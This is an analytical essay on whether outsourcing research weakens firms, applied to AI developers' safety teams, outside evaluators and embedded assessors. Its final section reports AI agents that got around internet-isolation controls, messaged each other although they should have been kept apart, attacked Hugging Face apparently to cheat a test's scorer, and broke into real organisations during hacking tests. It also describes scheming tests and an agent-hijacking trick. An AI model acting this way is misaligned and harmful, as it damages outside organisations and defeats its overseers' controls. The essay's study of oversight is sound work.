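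One study examined 761 manufacturers operating in Spain between 1990 and 2002. It measured each firm's spending on outside research in thousandths of sales, so a firm that spent 1% of its sales scored 10. It compared this with the number of products new to the firm that it introduced the following year, which averaged 2.5. The study used a negative binomial model, which suits counts that include many zeros. At low levels of spending, each extra thousandth of sales spent on outside research was associated with roughly 1% more new products.

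Both curves bent in the predicted direction, and the results were statistically significant. But the inverted U peaks at 178 per thousand and the ordinary U reaches its lowest point at 158, while the highest value in the sample was 98. No firm had reached either turning point, so the hollowing out is an extrapolation beyond the data. Across the range that Un and Rodríguez observed, the direct benefit of outsourcing kept rising, though more and more slowly, and the effect of combining it with internal research was negative throughout.

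Another reason to doubt the inverted U is that Un and Rodríguez found it only when their model included the combination of inside and outside research. Without that combination, the squared term was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the curve was effectively a line.

The survey also did not distinguish between the two kinds of learning. It recorded how much each firm spent on outside research, but not whether the firm put the results straight into a product or gave them to its own researchers. The measure of "learning by" outsourcing was outside spending multiplied by inside spending. Un and Rodríguez acknowledged that they had no data on the mechanisms they proposed and did not know whether firms had bought knowledge of components or of whole designs.

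Within the observed range, the Spanish results conflict with the German ones. German firms benefited slightly more from outside research if they did more of their own, while Spanish firms benefited slightly less. At the average level of internal research, the Spanish reduction was less than a tenth of the benefit. The difference may come from what each study counted. The Spanish survey counted products new to the firm, which a firm without researchers can obtain by buying a design its competitors already use. The German survey counted sales of products new to the market, which would not include copies of a competitor's product.

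### Banks and patent lawyers

A firm can keep launching products after it has lost the ability to judge its suppliers' work, so neither study tests hollowing out very directly. Two other studies looked at related abilities that outsourcing might weaken.

Weigelt (2009), in *The impact of outsourcing new technologies on integrative capabilities and performance*, studied banks adopting internet banking, some of which relied heavily on outside suppliers. A supplier can provide a working website, but the bank still has to connect the site to its accounts, loans and branches, and improve it as customers' habits change. Weigelt called the ability to do this "integrative capabilities", which is closer to absorptive capacity than to knowledge of how a product's parts interact. She argued that outsourcing banks would learn less by doing, invest less internally and have less use for their tacit knowledge.

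One study of banks combined survey responses with archival data and found that outsourcing had a negative effect on performance. The effect was weaker for banks with experience of earlier related technology, as Cohen and Levinthal would expect. But a bank with weak technical staff would have had more reason to hire a supplier, and might have performed poorly whoever built its website.

Internet banking was new to all of Weigelt's banks, so they had missed a chance to gain a skill rather than lost one. In *The Hidden Costs of Outsourcing*, Reitzig and Wagner (2010) tried to distinguish this missed learning from forgetting, which is closer to what happened at the cabinet company.

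One study examined 504 European companies that applied for many patents between 1980 and 2001. A company can have its own attorneys prepare an application or hire an outside law firm. Either way, someone has to search for prior art, meaning everything already public that might show the invention isn't new. The search also reveals which competitors are working on similar technology. An outside lawyer does not know the company's broader plans, and so may not realise which of these competitors matter.

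Reitzig and Wagner measured outsourcing by the share of a company's patent applications that outside lawyers filed. To measure what the company had lost, they counted how often it opposed competitors' patents, allowing for how many applications it filed itself. In Europe, a company can oppose a patent within nine months of its grant, which is a fairly cheap way to try to have it revoked. To do so, the company has to notice the patent in time and know the field well enough to attack it. Companies that outsourced more of their filing opposed fewer patents, even after Reitzig and Wagner allowed for companies that also outsourced the opposition work.

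To find out whether companies were forgetting, they compared the technologies in which each company filed for itself with those it gave to outside lawyers. Suppose a company works equally in engines and batteries, and outsources half its filing. It could give away all the battery work, or half the work in each field. In the first case nobody in-house practises on batteries, and the company may forget what it knew about them. In the second, it keeps some practice in both. Reitzig and Wagner measured the overlap on a scale from 0 to 1:

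similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ √[(a₁² + a₂² + …) × (b₁² + b₂² + …)]

Here a₁ is the share of in-house applications in the first technology, b₁ is the same share for outside applications, and so on through 30 technologies. A firm that outsources all its battery work and keeps all its engine work scores 0, and a firm that splits each field evenly between in-house and outside work scores 1. If the in-house work is 75% engines and the outside work is 75% batteries, the score is 0.6.

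They reasoned that a high overlap score should protect a company against forgetting but not particularly against missed learning, because a company that wants to keep up with new developments should concentrate on the fields that change fastest. Companies with more overlap offset part of the loss, which suggests that at least some of it came from forgetting. The result was less stable when they looked only at older applications.

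The losses were hidden because outside lawyers were good at obtaining patents. In separate work, Reitzig and Wagner had found that the more a company outsourced its patent applications, the more of them succeeded. A manager who judged the lawyers by the patents they obtained would see only an improvement, while the company became less aware of its competitors. Buying the missing information from the same lawyers would not fully solve the problem, because they would still know too little about the company's strategy.

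This is the best statistical evidence in this section that outsourcing one task can weaken a firm's ability to do another, but it has three main weaknesses. Firms that care little about patents may both hire outside lawyers and rarely oppose their competitors' patents. Firms on good terms with their competitors may also file few oppositions, even if they watch those competitors closely. Finally, preparing a patent application is not research, although both produce useful knowledge as a by-product.

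### When outsourcing fits

In *Do Make or Buy Decisions Matter?*, Leiblein, Reuer and Dalsace (2002) studied semiconductor companies that could manufacture their own chips or pay someone else to do it. They found that neither choice led to better technology in itself. Results depended on whether the choice suited the circumstances, particularly how easily a supplier could take advantage of the buyer. A company has good reason to make its own chips if it needs an unusual process and can find only one supplier, but it can safely buy them if it needs a standard process and has several suppliers to choose from.

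On this view, it is a mistake to ask how much outsourcing is too much, because two companies may outsource the same amount, one the right work and the other the wrong work. A curve based only on the amount would average the two. Fiat reached a similar conclusion when it sorted its components to decide which ones to design itself.

Leiblein and colleagues studied manufacturing, so their result is less reassuring for a firm that outsources the research it would need to supervise a manufacturer. A decision to outsource that suits a firm now may also not suit it later. A company might be right to outsource a standard process while it still has engineers who can tell that the process is standard, but wrong to do so five years later, after they have left. Still, Leiblein and colleagues' result undermines any claim that outsourcing generally makes firms less capable.

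### Why a curve across firms is not the history of one firm

The studies that estimate an inverted U mostly compare different firms, which chose how much to outsource. The curve therefore doesn't necessarily show that a single firm would gain from its first contracts and decline after too many.

An invented example shows how those choices could produce the whole curve:

| Type of firm | Outside research, as % of sales | Sales from new products, as % of sales |
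|---|---|---|
| Unambitious | 0 | 5 |
| Healthy | 2 | 12 |
| In trouble | 10 | 6 |

These figures rise and then fall when plotted on a graph, but they could do so even if outsourcing had no effect on any firm. In that case, the healthy firm would get 12% of its sales from new products whether it spent nothing on outside research or a tenth of its revenue, and the firm in trouble would get 6% even if it cancelled every contract. A manager who saw the graph and cut outside research from 10% of revenue to 2% would not increase the firm's share of sales from new products.

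Firms in trouble may well outsource more. Grimpe and Kaiser (2008), in *Gains and Pains from Contract Research*, note that a contractor is especially useful to a firm trying to catch up in a technology where it has little competence. In that case, weakness causes the outsourcing. Jungbauer, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *The Organization of Innovation*, offer another reason. A firm with a very profitable product does not want its next product to take sales from that one, and it has more control over what the new product will be like if the work is done in-house. A firm whose existing products earn little has less to protect, so it can outsource more freely. If it later does badly, the cause may be its poor products rather than the outsourcing.

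The bias can also make outsourcing look better than it is. In the 2010 German sample, firms that outsourced research were on average twice as large as the others, spent more on their own research and had more partners. Such firms might have innovated more than the others even without contractors. The earlier German study, which covered about 1,400 firms, found that experience with contracts and openness to outside knowledge led firms to contract out research. Both could easily help a firm innovate in other ways.

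Researchers can adjust for size, industry and anything else the survey recorded, but not for qualities it left out, such as good management. It is better to compare each firm with itself at different times, a method called fixed effects, which removes the influence of any quality that stays the same. Grimpe and Kaiser could not do this because they had only 1.2 observations per firm on average, and the firms they observed more than once had changed very little. Un and Rodríguez had up to 13 years of data but used a method that mixes differences between firms with changes within them, because they worried that fixed effects would drop every firm that never introduced a new product. Reitzig and Wagner had by far the best data, with more than 6,000 yearly observations, or about 12 per company.

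Un and Rodríguez looked for new products one year after the spending. If competence fades slowly, as in the earlier worked example of falling output, a firm that cuts its own research can look better for several years before it looks worse, so a study with a one-year lag would show only the improvement.

The sample may also omit some of the worst cases, because Grimpe and Kaiser included only firms that had introduced a new product. A company that had lost all ability to innovate would have been left out. They applied a standard statistical correction for this, and the results barely changed. But the correction relied heavily on the equations having the right form, because they used the same characteristics to predict which firms would innovate and to explain how much those firms innovated.

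### A study that could settle it

Outsourcing is difficult to observe because a researcher would need a full list of a firm's employees and its contracts with other firms (Deibler 2021). Deibler's own study of the wages of workers who stayed after outsourcing used a panel survey of nearly 5,000 German firms linked to administrative records. Researchers could use the same approach to track how many research staff left a firm in the ten years after it signed its first large contract to outsource research, and whether the firm replaced them.

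The study would also need firms that outsourced for reasons unrelated to their strength. A tax credit for contracted research, open only to firms with fewer than 250 employees, could provide such firms. Firms with 240 employees would be much like firms with 260, apart from the credit. If the smaller ones outsourced more and, eight years later, had fewer engineers and more trouble with their suppliers, the outsourcing would be a likely cause. Researchers would have to check that firms had not stayed small on purpose to qualify, and keep track of those that closed or changed owners.

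Studies could measure that trouble better if, instead of counting new products, they recorded how often a supplier's work ran over budget, how many faults the buyer found before accepting it, and how many faults the buyer's customers found afterwards. A buyer that finds fewer faults may have better suppliers or worse engineers, but if its customers are finding more, its engineers are probably missing them.

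## Who does safety research for AI developers: staffing, reorganisations and outside contracts

A study of that kind would need a list of each firm's research staff, which AI developers do not publish. The idea that they are shrinking their safety teams and relying on outsiders comes largely from news about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In February 2026 it dissolved a team with "alignment" in its name and announced a grant for independent research on alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developer intends. Using Fiat's experience to predict what happens next would assume that the teams have shrunk and that outsiders now do their former work, and the evidence for each is weaker than it appears from the headlines.

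### Counting the staff

Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) gives one estimate of how many people work on safety at AI developers. She asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI for staff figures, but they declined. Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, then searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for her. According to the reprint in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, it identified 373 people working full time on safety at the four developers, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%.

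Glass.ai counted generously, including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting faults. Some of the 373 may therefore not have been employees. Olson acknowledged that the search probably missed other people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but would not supply better ones. Anthropic objected that the 119 people attributed to it left out many whose daily work was reducing risk, because the company spread safety work across its main teams. That may be true, but spreading the work also makes it harder to notice if less of it gets done.

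Even a perfect count cannot show a trend, because it covers only one date. The percentage can mislead too. Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers among 2,000 employees, and a year later has 150 among 4,000. Their share of the workforce has fallen from 5% to 3.75%, although the team has grown by half. According to Mentat's news digest *Safety's rounding error*, OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its workforce in 2026, so its percentage might fall even if it lost no safety researchers. For hollowing out, the number of researchers matters more than the percentage, because hiring salespeople does not reduce the researchers' technical competence.

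Comparing two different counts doesn't reliably show growth either. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the world's full-time technical safety staff at 604 in one edition and 620 in another, about twice the author's estimate for 2022. It listed organisations that work on AI safety and estimated each one's staff from its website or, for some large companies, its published research. The larger total included 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta. If Glass.ai's later figure of 119 were comparable, Anthropic's team would have tripled in six months. More likely, the definitions differed, because Glass.ai also looked for people who keep systems secure and protect users from harm, while the earlier analysis looked for full-time research teams.

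The doubling since 2022 is somewhat better evidence, because the same person made both estimates. But it covers the whole field, and the four developers accounted for only about 15% of the 2025 total, so one company's team could have shrunk while the field doubled.

### Counting the papers

Published papers are easier to count than safety researchers. A 2026 study used a language model to identify AI safety papers, by title and abstract, among all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019. The number of safety papers rose from nine in 2019 to 999 in 2026, before the last of that year's conferences had taken place, and their share of all papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%.

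Most of the growth came from researchers with no visible link to the established safety organisations or their funders. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with about 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. Developers therefore have far more outside research to draw on than in 2019, whatever has happened to their own teams.

Inside and outside work are hard to separate in the same data. Google DeepMind's researchers led 42 of the safety papers, but the company's name appears on 107. Someone outside the company led the other 65, often with a DeepMind employee as co-author or mentor. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, led more papers than any developer. If a DeepMind employee supervises a MATS fellow, the company gets some research from a person it does not employ, and its own researcher stays in practice.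 Grimpe and Kaiser's results also favoured joint work with partners, so such papers are hardly a sign that a company is losing competence.

Counting conference papers also misses much of what developers publish on their own websites. Another count covered 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, all published by the end of 2025. A language model classified each by its title as about safety or not. Safety's share seemed to be rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, the reverse of their reputations, but readers soon pointed out that the count had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog. Developers also publish little of the research that makes their models more capable, so the share depends heavily on what they choose to keep secret. A company that began writing more about its products would appear to be neglecting safety even if its safety researchers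 were doing as much work as before.

### OpenAI's reorganisations

The record is clearer for individual teams, at least at OpenAI. In 2023 the company set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves, and promised 20% of its computing power for this work. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike said that his team had not received the promised computing power, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would keep its 20% commitment, according to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*. Sutskever founded his own company, and Leike joined Anthropic. Leike also criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" first, according to Fortune (2025).

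Later in 2024 OpenAI also broke up AGI Readiness, a group that advised it on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. The Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI created in September 2024 and dissolved in February 2026, had only six or seven members and mainly explained the company's mission to staff and the public. It was not a successor to Superalignment, despite the similar name. Its leader, Josh Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist, and the others moved to other teams. OpenAI probably lost very little technical knowledge by dissolving it.

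The Preparedness team was more important. It assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, shortly after moving its safety staff back into the research organisation. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), published by The Next Web, repeated the report, which a spokesperson then denied to The Next Web. OpenAI said that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

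The Financial Times had written that senior staff in existing teams were taking over each subject, and The Next Web noted that OpenAI did not dispute this. The two accounts disagree about whether specialists in several teams who report to one executive still amount to a Preparedness team. This matters because some risks cross subjects. A model that is fairly good at both biology and hacking may be more dangerous than the test for either subject suggests, so somebody has to consider the results together. Jain may do this. The Next Web also gave the case for the new arrangement, which is that a central risk team can be too far from the engineers who build the models, and its warnings too easy to ignore.

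OpenAI could evidently still judge some risks afterwards. In early August it slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached what the company called a critical threshold. But a loss of judgement usually takes time to show, so a sound decision a week or two later is weak evidence that nothing was lost.

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. They later said they were worried that the company was retreating from a promise to let outside evaluators work inside it, according to NPR's report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, carried by Boise State Public Radio. Mowshowitz is generally scathing about OpenAI in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, but wrote that the company had felt forced to fire them, which suggests that OpenAI thought it had cause. Neither account shows that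 OpenAI fired them for defending the evaluators.

One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the July attack by its AI agents on the software platform Hugging Face, so his job resembled that of an intelligent customer at a nuclear site. David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with each major launch, resigned at about the same time and said the companies building AI were not being nearly careful enough.

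Reports of these events often treat resignations, dismissals and transfers as the same kind of loss, but they have different effects on what a company knows:

| Date | Event at OpenAI | Who left the company | Who moved within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | End of Superalignment | Sutskever and Leike | Remaining researchers |
| February 2026 | End of Mission Alignment | Nobody at first, but Achiam had gone by August | Achiam and the rest of the team |
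| July 2026 | Safety moves back into research | Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety | Safety staff, to a new place in the organisation |
| July 2026 | Reported break-up of Preparedness | Apparently nobody | Dylan Scandinaro, its leader, and the work itself |
| October 2026 | Dismissals and a resignation | Korbak, two other researchers and Robinson | Nobody |

Eight people in the table left OpenAI. Mentat cites a reported but unverified figure of about 200 for the company's safety staff, so the departures could be a small part of the total. But five of the eight had led a team, the whole safety organisation or its public reports, and such leaders often act as gatekeepers between groups. A company that keeps its researchers but repeatedly loses their leaders may still know a great deal and have trouble acting on it.

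OpenAI can still consult employees who have changed teams. Scandinaro, for example, now works on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves, which is close to part of his old job. But the company can later lose their expertise. Achiam left within about six months of his transfer, and a specialist who stays may fall out of practice because the field changes so quickly.

### The other developers

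Anthropic has lost safety staff too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, quit in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Scandinaro left for OpenAI the same month. But Anthropic had already gained Leike, and Fortune reported that its commitment to safety seemed to attract engineers from its rivals. Moves between developers don't reduce the field's expertise, but they matter a good deal to the company that loses the expert. Totals for the whole field don't show that loss, and Weidenbaum's national research figures had the same limitation.

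The clearest growth was at Google DeepMind, whose AGI safety and alignment team reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI work, but the 2025 staff analysis listed a new alignment and safety group of about five people there.

Mentat puts xAI's safety team at two or three people, a figure that is again unverified. If it is right, xAI can hardly be hollowing out, because it never had much of a safety team to lose. It would be more like Weigelt's banks, which had missed a chance to learn.

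OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly and lost several of the people who led it, but there is no good evidence that developers as a group employ fewer safety researchers than they used to. The field and DeepMind's safety team have both grown, which is slight evidence against a decline.

### Grants and outside tests

The other half of the premise is that outsiders now do the work these teams once did. Developers have obtained outside safety work through grants, tests of particular models and, most recently, assessors who work on site.

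A grant pays for research that the developer does not direct. In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for research on controlling very capable AI systems. The Superalignment team was still at work then, so the grants did not replace it. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that Britain's AI Security Institute had set up. By August OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, enough to bring in $7.5 million in less than two hours. Grants of this size add a little to public knowledge, the T in Cohen and Levinthal's equation, but would not pay for many of OpenAI's own researchers. Philanthropy seems to matter much more to independent researchers. Of the conference papers on safety, 120 credited the foundation Open Philanthropy, and 10 credited the next most common philanthropic funder.

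Outside testing is closer to what the cabinet company bought from its laboratory. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that outside evaluators had tested early versions of its models since GPT-4 in 2023. Their tests of GPT-5 covered its ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments and attack computer systems. OpenAI said these tests supplemented its own. In reply to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, OpenAI named the testers of an earlier model, o3. They were American and British government institutes and three independent groups: METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for hidden misbehaviour; and Pattern Labs.

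These arrangements can reveal faults that the developer has missed. CAISI, the American government institute, found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. The weaknesses seemed useless to an attacker until CAISI combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). OpenAI cooperated voluntarily, and its own security staff helped find and fix the faults.

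Some projects are better described as joint research. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests for "scheming", in which an AI system pretends to be aligned while pursuing some other aim. OpenAI developed the tests with Apollo, and its researchers learned how such tests work by helping to build them, much as Toyota's engineers learned electronics by making some themselves.

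Apollo nonetheless argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testing came too late. It said that, until recently, evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then, the developer may have been using the model internally for months, and the model could already have done damage or interfered with the training of its successor. Testers who see only the model also cannot tell whether the company's monitoring works. Developers gave METR more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, sharing their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored them. They also decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

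### The agreements of November 2026

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with agreed access to its models, data and staff. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit such assessors and give them the same access as employees, and on 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as its assessors. Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave.

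Their tasks differ considerably, as the extracts in Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the assessors' own announcements make clear:

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with relevant training data, monitoring records and approved staff |
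| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that OpenAI can correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Saved versions of the model from that run, with records of its behaviour and of the monitoring |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

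(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. It can also teach the model to cheat if cheating earns the reward.)

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI can withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is embarrassing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

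Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, and Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the records Apollo can see do not show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo cannot report it. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers would not know what was left out.

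Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. Transluce's staff will have six weeks from early December, with access to at least one model OpenAI uses only internally. They will also see the models' raw "chains of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

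The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. This is a serious gap, given Apollo's argument that some of the worst risks arise before release. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes there. If its members understand the findings, the committee may learn of problems that the public cannot.

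METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, and its job includes looking for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors have missed. METR's second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, was only a preliminary agreement in November. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also passed on a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. An attempt to buy a specialist supplier would suggest that OpenAI wanted the expertise in-house.

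Apart from Goodfire's, the agreements leave most of the underlying work with OpenAI. Transluce reviews alignment tests that the company has designed, and METR looks for what the company's monitors missed. The amount of labour is also modest. Six people working for four months do two person-years of work, which is about 1% of what 200 safety employees do in a year, or about 13% of what the 15 researchers whom the 2025 analysis credited to OpenAI would do. OpenAI therefore depends on these outside groups far less than Fiat did on its suppliers.

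### Whether this is employee-like access

Many researchers thought the agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Outsiders cannot ask to see a test they don't know exists, and Von Arx said that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

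Korbak wrote that OpenAI was quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise". He argued that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors had the same access as employees, instead of being hired for a specific job. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that a company should not have the final say over much of what its assessors investigate. The article also pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

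OpenAI replied that embedded assessments had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list and could seek official statements about what they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the American government and leading AI companies. Mowshowitz found that claim plausible but noticed that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

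The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI's strongest defence is about sequence, since a company might reasonably start with a few narrow projects before letting outsiders read its internal messages. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that access would achieve little if the findings had no influence on development decisions, and none of the published terms obliges OpenAI to act on the assessors' findings.

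Anthropic's programme is harder to assess because the company had promised more than it had visibly done. It made the original pledge, but TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reported in November that OpenAI seemed to be the first to put the idea into practice. Anthropic offered employee-level access. OpenAI's agreements were narrower, but they had named assessors and, in Transluce's case, a starting date.

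## Whether the industrial evidence applies to AI developers

OpenAI's embedded assessors will report to people inside the company, and their findings will do little good if nobody there can tell which are sound. Fiat's managers had roughly the same problem judging their suppliers' designs. Two episodes in the summer of 2026 give some direct evidence on whether this is happening to AI developers. In the first, a contractor's tests went wrong and nobody noticed for months. In the second, outsiders investigated a failure at OpenAI.

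### The tests at Irregular

Irregular builds imitation computer networks to test how well AI models can hack. In each test, a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company uses outside testers because they give an independent assessment and offer more varied test environments than it could build alone.

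Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Irregular's machines did have access, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In six test runs, the earliest in April, the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the three incidents until late July. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its past test runs for anything similar, found suspicious records, and stopped all its hacking tests. It had identified all three incidents by the next day and told Irregular on 27 July.

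Other customers had the same problem. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service, as Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, reported. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had inadvertently broken into three companies' systems in May. By then Irregular was describing the incidents at Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI as a single issue, which it said it had told the developers about in late July, according to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. (OpenAI's incident with Irregular was separate from the Hugging Face attack.)

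Constantin treated the incident more as a failure of supplier management than as a sign of what the models can do. That seems right, and Fiat's engineers would have recognised the fault. Anthropic wrote the instructions and Irregular built the machines. Each may have looked fine alone, but the instructions and the machines contradicted each other, and nobody compared them.

Comparing them would not have taken rare expertise, since somebody could have tried to open an ordinary web page from a test machine. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have checked the set-up beforehand and watched the tests more closely. Its staff understood what they were seeing within a day of looking, so they apparently still had the ability to judge Irregular's work but had not used it. Anthropic's position was closer to Boeing's than to Fiat's, because Boeing's engineers could easily miss trouble in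 a factory they had not visited.

The other developers may also have found out because of Anthropic. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it told its customers in late July. This is an inference from the two companies' accounts, and another developer may have found its own incident first. If the inference is right, one customer's staff helped several others, but they started looking only because of a competitor's accident.

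Meta attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. Anthropic described failings on both sides, but said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone" and check its contractors more rigorously. ONR would expect a nuclear site licensee to take Anthropic's position, because a licensee cannot pass its responsibility to a contractor. But public statements are poor evidence of how closely either company had supervised the tests.

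None of these accounts shows what the developers had asked Irregular to guarantee, or who at each company had to approve the set-up before a test began. The number of incidents is also unclear. In early August, Irregular declined to say whether other clients had had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Its own analysis a week later gave no total (The Blaze, 2026, *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*).

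### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's internal tests, where its models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A developer that did all its safety testing in-house could therefore have had the same accident. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) both reported that OpenAI had warning signs weeks earlier and did not act on them in time. Railtrack and its contractor had likewise known about the bad rail at Hatfield.

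OpenAI brought in outsiders for the investigation. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, and the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research assessed how the models had behaved, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined records of AI agents, which are copies of a model that each work on a task. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how a test's automatic scorer worked, in order to cheat it.

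OpenAI had planned a two-day visit for the investigators. It first supplied about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied a fuller set of 1,196. Nine of its researchers also answered questions in some depth. The investigators needed the extra time, because they learned only on their third visit that a word in the agents' messages, which they had taken for a project phase, was an agent's name.

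OpenAI wrote that the outside assessment informed its own analysis. The company evidently had people who could find the right records, explain how they had selected them and use the answers. The cabinet company could not have done this after its last two compressor engineers retired, so the inquiry is modest evidence that OpenAI had not hollowed out by August 2026. It provides little evidence about the period after OpenAI dismissed Korbak, its technical contact for the inquiry.

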